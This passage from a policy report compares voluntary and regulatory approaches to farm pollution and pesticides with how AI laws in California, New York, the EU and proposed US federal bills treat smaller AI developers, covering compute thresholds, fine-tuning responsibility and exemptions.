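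In 2015 the Des Moines water utility also went to court, suing the drainage districts of three rural Iowa counties over nitrate in the Raccoon River. The Iowa Supreme Court held that the districts were immune from claims for damages, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 2017. The judge thought the nitrate problem might be one for the legislature, which has kept the state's strategy voluntary.

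In the late 1990s the British government considered a tax on pesticides, and in 2001 farming and chemical organisations launched the Voluntary Initiative to avoid it. Under the initiative, farmers have their sprayers tested, train the people who use them and plan how to keep pesticides out of water. By 2006 tested sprayers covered more than four fifths of the sprayed area, and the government never introduced the tax.

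Those figures count activities, and even a well-maintained sprayer can apply a chemical that ends up in a river. Water companies kept finding metaldehyde, a slug poison, in the rivers they drew from, despite an industry campaign to keep it out. The government banned its outdoor use from 2022, citing the danger to birds and mammals. The scheme is also no longer wholly voluntary, because European law made sprayer tests compulsory from 2016. The industry had organised these tests, among other measures, to avoid a tax. In 2025 the government set a target of cutting the potential harm from pesticides by 10 per cent by 2030, but it did not revive the tax.

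### The pesticide law that the EU gave up

In June 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation to halve the use and risk of chemical pesticides by 2030. It would have replaced a 2009 directive that let member states set their own targets, many of which were vague. Farm organisations argued that the regulation would reduce harvests when the war in Ukraine had already disrupted food supplies.

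The European Parliament rejected the proposal in November 2023. In February 2024, while farmers were blocking roads in several countries, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced that she would withdraw it. The 2009 directive stayed in force, so farmers remained under the existing rules rather than a purely voluntary system. But an industry that watched this would reasonably take the next threat of regulation less seriously, and so have less reason to adopt practices voluntarily.

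### What separates the cases

| Case | Sudden crisis | Could officials trace the harm? | Industry leaders | Court action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everglades | No | Yes, at the farms' pumps | Resisted, then bargained | Decisive |
| Maryland | Yes | No | Mostly resisted | Not a factor |
| Leafy greens | Yes | Yes, to one field | Wanted everyone bound | Not decisive |
| New Zealand | No | Partly, since fences are visible | Had made fencing a condition of supply | Not decisive |
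| Iowa | Repeated nitrate alerts | To rivers, but rarely to farms | Resisted | Failed |
| Britain | No | To rivers, but rarely to farms | Ran a scheme to avoid a tax | Not a factor |
| European Union | No | Rarely | Resisted | Not a factor |

A visible crisis speeds up the shift from voluntary programmes to regulation. Maryland passed its law within a year of the fish kills, and California's handlers reached their agreement within months of the spinach outbreak. But Florida and New Zealand regulated without a crisis, and years with high nitrate levels in Iowa have led to warnings and a lawsuit but no rule for farms.

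Florida and Iowa are the most useful states to compare, because both had polluted water, powerful farm industries and a lawsuit. The federal government could sue Florida for failing to enforce its own standard, whereas the Des Moines utility had to sue drainage districts that could not be made to pay damages. Pollution was also easier to measure in Florida. Water leaves the Everglades farms through pumps, where the agency can sample it, but most Iowa fields drain through buried pipes that nobody monitors. A regulator who wanted to set a limit for each Iowa farm would first have to find out what each farm releases.

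The number of companies involved may matter as much as the crisis. Two companies farm most of the Everglades area, about a hundred handlers sold nearly all of California's leafy greens, and one cooperative bought most of New Zealand's milk. Officials there could negotiate with a few organisations that could reach everyone else. Maryland had thousands of farms and no such organisations, and it spent years collecting plans. Iowa has about 87,000 farms. If so, rules for small AI developers would be easier to apply through model suppliers and hosting websites than through the developers themselves.

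Industry support helps bring about regulation, but it isn't necessary. Florida's sugar growers and Maryland's farmers both resisted, but a court in Florida and a governor facing a public-health scare in Maryland had taken up the matter, and neither needed the farmers' consent. Segerson thought three things could help make a voluntary scheme work: public money, market demand and the political will to regulate. Iowa has some public money, but not nearly enough for 23 million acres, and there is little sign of the other two.

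Seven cases that differ in so many ways cannot show which factor matters most. They are also a poor guide to how often voluntary schemes fail, because people write about schemes that end in a scandal or a lawsuit more often than schemes that quietly solve the problem or achieve nothing. For a better estimate, a researcher could start from a complete list, such as the more than 60 voluntary programmes the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had developed by 2011, and record for each one whether regulation followed, how soon, and whether the harm had fallen by then.

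### Preparing the way for regulation or delaying it

Critics argue that voluntary programmes delay regulation that would be better, because officials can point to a programme when anyone complains, which eases the pressure to regulate. *Voluntary Regulation* (Inaraja Vera, 2025), a law-review article, sets out this objection and then answers it. Some companies have joined voluntary schemes to head off compulsory rules. Minnesota openly offered farmers a delay, promising to exempt them from future rules if they joined its water-quality scheme.

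Inaraja Vera replies that a voluntary programme can make regulation more likely. It can subsidise a new technology until it is common, and it can change what people in an industry regard as normal, so they resist less when a practice becomes compulsory. He gives three American examples. Congress subsidised carbon capture in 2022, and in 2024 the EPA issued a rule for coal-fired power stations that relied on it. The EPA regulated a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals after companies agreed to phase out some of them. The government banned certain refrigerants in 2010, three years after the EPA started GreenChill, a voluntary programme with similar aims.

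These examples show that a voluntary programme need not prevent regulation, but they are much weaker evidence that it helps. In 1993 the EPA had already set 2010 as the date for banning the main refrigerant, so GreenChill cannot have caused that ban, though it may have made the ban easier to adapt to. The chemical companies' programme set its final goal for 2015, and the first national limits on those chemicals in drinking water came in 2024. A critic could count those nine years as delay. Inaraja Vera leaves open whether the carbon-capture subsidy was a necessary step, and says that the power-station rule might not survive the second Trump administration.

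New Zealand's experience supports him better. By 2020 dairy farmers had spent years putting up fences, so a law requiring them was unlikely to cause outrage. Beef and deer farmers had not been through an accord and still had more to lose, and much of the law that applied to them was repealed. The same history also supports the critics. The rules came 17 years after the first accord, and for much of that time the public had an uptake figure about twice as high as the independent one. Without the accord, the government might have regulated earlier, or it might have tried and failed, leaving fewer fences.

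California also fits the preparation account, since handlers and state inspectors had worked with detailed standards for years before the FDA wrote its produce rule. Such preparation isn't always necessary. Sugar farms in the Everglades had little or no earlier voluntary programme and still met their target at once, though the target was easy and the farmers had helped choose the measures.

Britain is the clearest case of delay, because the industry created the Voluntary Initiative to stop a tax and there is still no tax. Whether this did any harm depends on how much a tax would have reduced the pesticide reaching the water, which nobody can observe. The critics' argument seems stronger in Iowa, where the strategy has no deadline for farmers' cuts and no rule that takes effect if they fall short. The state can therefore describe each additional acre of cover crops as progress while the nitrate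 load stays high. But Iowa might not regulate its farms even if the strategy disappeared. Inaraja Vera argues that a voluntary programme is usually better than nothing where farmers have enough political power to block a law, and Iowa's farmers have that power.

Both accounts can be right about different schemes. Legislators can learn from an independent survey like New Zealand's that volunteers have fallen short and what a rule would have to change. A scheme that counts only its own activities, or promises its members an exemption, gives legislators little reason to act. For AI developers, whether outsiders check a pledge and what happens at its deadline therefore matter more than whether the pledge exists.

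The prospect of regulation can also discourage people from joining voluntary programmes, contrary to the simple models in which a threat always helps. Inaraja Vera describes landowners who stay out of conservation programmes because they fear giving an agency information that it could later use to regulate them. Maryland's farmers had a similar worry about their nutrient plans. A small AI developer takes the same risk when it reports an incident to a government body. Developers might report more if officials promised not to use the reports for enforcement than if officials made a stronger threat of regulation.

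Voluntary programmes can also follow regulation, covering people the law leaves out. Inaraja Vera gives the example of diesel engines. American emission standards apply only to new engines, and old ones last for decades, so Congress paid owners to replace them or clean them up. The EPA estimated that this saved 520 million gallons of fuel between 2008 and 2018. The produce rule similarly leaves out farms below its $25,000 threshold, even though their lettuce can carry the same bacteria as a large farm's. Advice or grants may be the only way to reach these farms.

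## How AI law treats smaller developers

California, New York and the European Union have turned some of the AI industry's voluntary promises into legal duties. The two states' laws mainly cover the large companies that had made the promises. The EU's rules cover many more developers, but a small firm usually has to document its model rather than test it for dangerous capabilities.

### California and New York

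Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, in 2024. He then convened a group of experts to propose a different approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The state enacted the successor bill, SB 53, in September 2025. Legislators noted in it that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, as many had promised to do in Seoul, but that not all of them reported enough (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI laws). The law therefore made the frameworks compulsory.

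SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliated companies had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. When they release a model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, such as the risk that the model will help someone kill more than 50 people.

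A frontier developer with less revenue has lighter duties. It must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk or punish employees who raise concerns about it. But the law's fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up that spent heavily on training but had few sales could fail to report an incident without risking these fines.

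Under SB 53, a large developer can now be fined for breaking its own framework, whereas the White House and Seoul pledges carried no fines. The developer can still weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 would have required companies to explain the retreats from earlier promises that the Future of Life Institute described, but it would not have prevented them.

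New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the act, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Large frontier developers must also pay the running costs of the office that oversees them.

The amendment changed which companies count as large. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reports that the original test was whether a company had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The new test is based on sales, which a start-up spending its investors' money may not have. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois has since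 enacted a frontier AI law too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Neither California's law nor New York's seems to cover a company that only fine-tunes someone else's frontier model, because both define a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, the necessary computing power.

### The EU's lower thresholds

The EU's AI Act has two levels of rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly that many operations. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 such models by July 2025, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general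 purpose AI model or not*.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU. The European Commission can also classify a model below that level as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

| | California and New York | EU, all general-purpose models | EU, models with systemic risk |
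|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²³, as a guide | Over 10²⁵, or designation |
| Revenue test | $500 million for most duties and all fines listed below | None | None |
| Main duties | Safety framework, public report on each model, incident reports | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | The same, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
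| Largest fine | $1 million per violation (up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same |
| In force | 1 January 2026 (California), 1 January 2027 (New York) | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | The same |

Developers whose models were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

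A small company with a model between the two EU thresholds must document how it tested the model, but it has no specific duty to look for dangerous capabilities. If it publishes the model under a free and open-source licence, it is exempt from the technical documentation requirement, though it still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, the company loses this exemption if it charges for the model or limits it to non-commercial use.

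A company that trains a model using more than 10²⁵ operations must test it, report incidents and keep it secure, even if the company is small and the model is open-source. The company can ask the European Commission to reclassify the model if it can show that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. Having safeguards in place does not exempt it from these duties.

### When fine-tuning makes a developer responsible

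Under the EU rules, a company that fine-tunes another firm's model becomes responsible for it if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission treats a change as significant if it took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. If a company retrains all of a model's parameters, the comparison therefore depends mainly on the amount of data. If a developer in Beijing trained a model on 12 trillion tokens, a start-up in Paris would have to fine-tune it on more than 4 trillion to reach the threshold. A start-up that used 100 million tokens would fall short by a factor of 40,000.

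If a start-up cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for an original that poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for one that does not. A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. However, if the original posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the company also takes on the heavier duties.

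The Commission expects few companies to cross the threshold for now. Nabla, which fine-tuned Whisper for medical transcription, is an especially unlikely case, because a model that only transcribes speech may not be general enough to count.

The amount of computing power used in fine-tuning is a poor measure of how much it changes a model's risks. Lawyers writing for the blog Technology's Legal Edge have seen fine-tuning on fairly small datasets quickly and materially change what a model can do. Removing safeguards can also take little computing power. Because the one-third computing threshold is only a guide, a regulator could argue that someone who removed the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model had significantly changed its risk. But the Commission's FAQ describes the threshold as the specific case in which a fine-tuner becomes responsible, so developers have little reason to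 expect that argument.

### Who signed the EU code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet these compulsory duties. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while those that don't must persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate. In Segerson and Miceli's model, a firm takes voluntary measures to avoid regulation, but the Act applies whether or not a company signs the code, and signing only makes compliance easier to prove.

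The Commission also promised that, for the first year, it would not treat signatories as having broken the code if they did not carry out all of it immediately. That period ended in August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine companies.

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 21 names, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission does not explain the difference.

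About nine of the 21 are small firms. Three are frontier developers (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI), and five are other large companies (Amazon, Fastweb, IBM, Microsoft and ServiceNow). Of the remaining 13, Cohere, Mistral and Writer are well-funded companies, and Almawave belongs to a large Italian technology group. The other nine are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, LINAGORA, Open Hippo and Pleias. The count is rough because the list gives no staff numbers. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish many of the leading open-weight models, are not on the list.

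For these nine firms, following the code probably means mostly paperwork. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, but its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A firm without such a model can follow the relevant parts of the code by completing a documentation form and adopting a copyright policy. Its signature is therefore not evidence that it tests for dangerous capabilities or protects its model weights.

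### The AI Pact and relief for small firms

More companies joined the Commission's earlier voluntary scheme, the AI Pact, which had less demanding commitments. More than 100 signed in September 2024, before most of the AI Act applied. Their core pledges were to adopt a strategy for governing AI, identify which of their systems the Act was likely to class as high-risk, and teach their staff about AI, none of which required testing a model.

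The pact may have been more useful to small firms as a source of advice. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission compiled answers to questions about the rules, some of which were raised in the pact's webinars. Extension agents do similar work when they answer farmers' questions about a new programme.

The Act's rules on high-risk systems, which apply based on what a product does, are a bigger concern for many smaller developers. A five-person firm that ranks job applicants is likely to have a high-risk product even if it rents the model from OpenAI. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them less than a week before the deadline. ACT's *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026) explains that they will now apply to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from December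 2027, and to AI built into products such as toys from August 2028. ACT is a trade group that lobbied for relief on behalf of small technology companies.

The same law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extended help for small and medium-sized firms to somewhat larger firms with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover below €150 million. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists simpler documentation, quality-management rules that account for a firm's size, and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision. The AI Act's general penalty rules also limit these firms' fines to the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover.

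Developers of general-purpose models got no comparable relief from their duties, as ACT complained. A model developer with a turnover of €5 million could in theory be fined €15 million, although fines must be proportionate. ACT also wanted more templates and practical tools, which would have lowered the cost of complying without weakening the rules.

Some new EU duties apply to companies of any size. Since August 2026, chatbot providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Since 2 December 2026, the law has also banned AI systems that generate child abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the ban also covers systems that companies put on the EU market without reasonable measures to prevent such use.

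That ban is the clearest case of a voluntary safety practice becoming compulsory for small developers. Invoke and Metaphysic had promised Thorn they would take steps to prevent child abuse material. A small company offering an image generator in the EU must now take such steps whether or not it has signed a pledge.

### Three federal proposals in the United States

Congress had passed none of the three main proposals for regulating frontier AI by early December 2026. In July, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would base duties such as outside audits and incident reports on a developer's size. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin said the bill was aimed at only a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*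 that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

If the revised FRONTIER Act keeps the original's focus on the largest developers, it would hardly affect smaller ones. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It would not affect a company that builds customer-service agents on a rented model, but it could affect an open-weight publisher close to the frontier.

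The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties. That liability could affect small developers of AI agents, depending on which developers the final text covers. Most of the proposal's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if it passed quickly, it would put little immediate pressure on developers.

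### The argument over exemptions

The main argument for sparing small firms is that compliance has high fixed costs. ACT cites Commission estimates that complying with the rules for one high-risk product costs hundreds of thousands of euros. A cost of €300,000 would be 15 per cent of annual revenue for a firm with sales of €2 million, but 0.015 per cent for one with sales of €2 billion. California's legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". If high costs forced small firms to close, customers would depend even more on a few large developers.

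Exemptions also remove the threat of regulation, since a firm that expects never to be regulated cannot spare itself any later burden by adopting safety practices voluntarily. Even an inexpensive duty can have some effect. For example, the law could require developers who fine-tune a model to publish the results of one basic safety test supplied by a public body.

The more serious objection is that computing thresholds stay fixed while the computing needed to train a model with a given capability falls. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and developers then cut the computing needed by two thirds each year. After one year, a company could build an equally dangerous model with about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below California's threshold. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would still cover such models after two years, but not after three.

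California's revenue test creates a gap even sooner. A company that published an open-weight model as good at cyberattacks as GLM-5.3 could not be fined under SB 53 if its revenue was below $500 million, no matter how much computing power it had used. The American rule on fresh produce has a similar gap for small farms.

California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation might then be needed. This is a very weak threat, because it sets no deadline and doesn't indicate what a firm could do to avoid regulation. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's thresholds. It must keep them aimed at frontier models and well-resourced developers, so it could easily recommend raising the computing threshold as the leading models grow.

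The EU's definition of systemic risk has a related weakness. It compares a model with the most advanced ones, and the Commission expects the standard to rise as those models improve. A developer may therefore have a stronger case for lighter treatment once better models appear, even if its own model can still help someone attack a hospital's network.

Exempting small firms is easier to defend when harms add up gradually than when a single release could do great damage. For capabilities that could do such damage, a better rule would depend on what a model can do, and public money would cover some of small developers' testing costs. Regulators would still need an inexpensive way to decide which models to examine. They could select models trained with more than a set amount of computing, provided they lowered that threshold as training became more efficient.

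### Whether firms acted early or left the market

There is some evidence that companies acted before a law required them to, but little of it concerns safety work at small firms. The first companies had signed the EU code by the day before the general-purpose rules began to apply, probably with that deadline in mind, but signing does not show that they changed how they develop models. The large developers had safety frameworks before SB 53, but their earlier pledges could explain this just as well as the prospect of legislation.

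Civitai, a smaller company, cited new laws as one reason for its ban on models of real people. But payment companies could cut off its income at once, so the laws may have added little to that pressure.

The EU's postponement of its deadline from August 2026 to December 2027 could discourage developers from acting early in future. A start-up that had prepared its recruitment software for the original date spent the money 16 months before it needed to, while a rival that waited lost nothing. Both may take the new deadline less seriously, just as farmers had reason to doubt the next threat of regulation after the EU dropped its pesticide law.

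Evidence that compliance costs have driven small AI firms out of business is also lacking. ACT would have good reason to publicise such cases, but its account of the 2026 changes gives cost estimates and names no firm that closed or left the EU. This does not show that the costs are harmless, because the high-risk rules do not yet apply and the American state laws leave out nearly all small firms.

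Before the December 2027 deadline, researchers could record which small companies sell recruitment or credit-scoring software in the EU, then check a year after the deadline which of them still do. They could compare these companies with similar firms whose products are not high-risk, since many start-ups close for reasons unrelated to regulation. They could also look for an unusual number of companies with just under 750 employees, which would suggest that some were staying small to keep the lighter rules.
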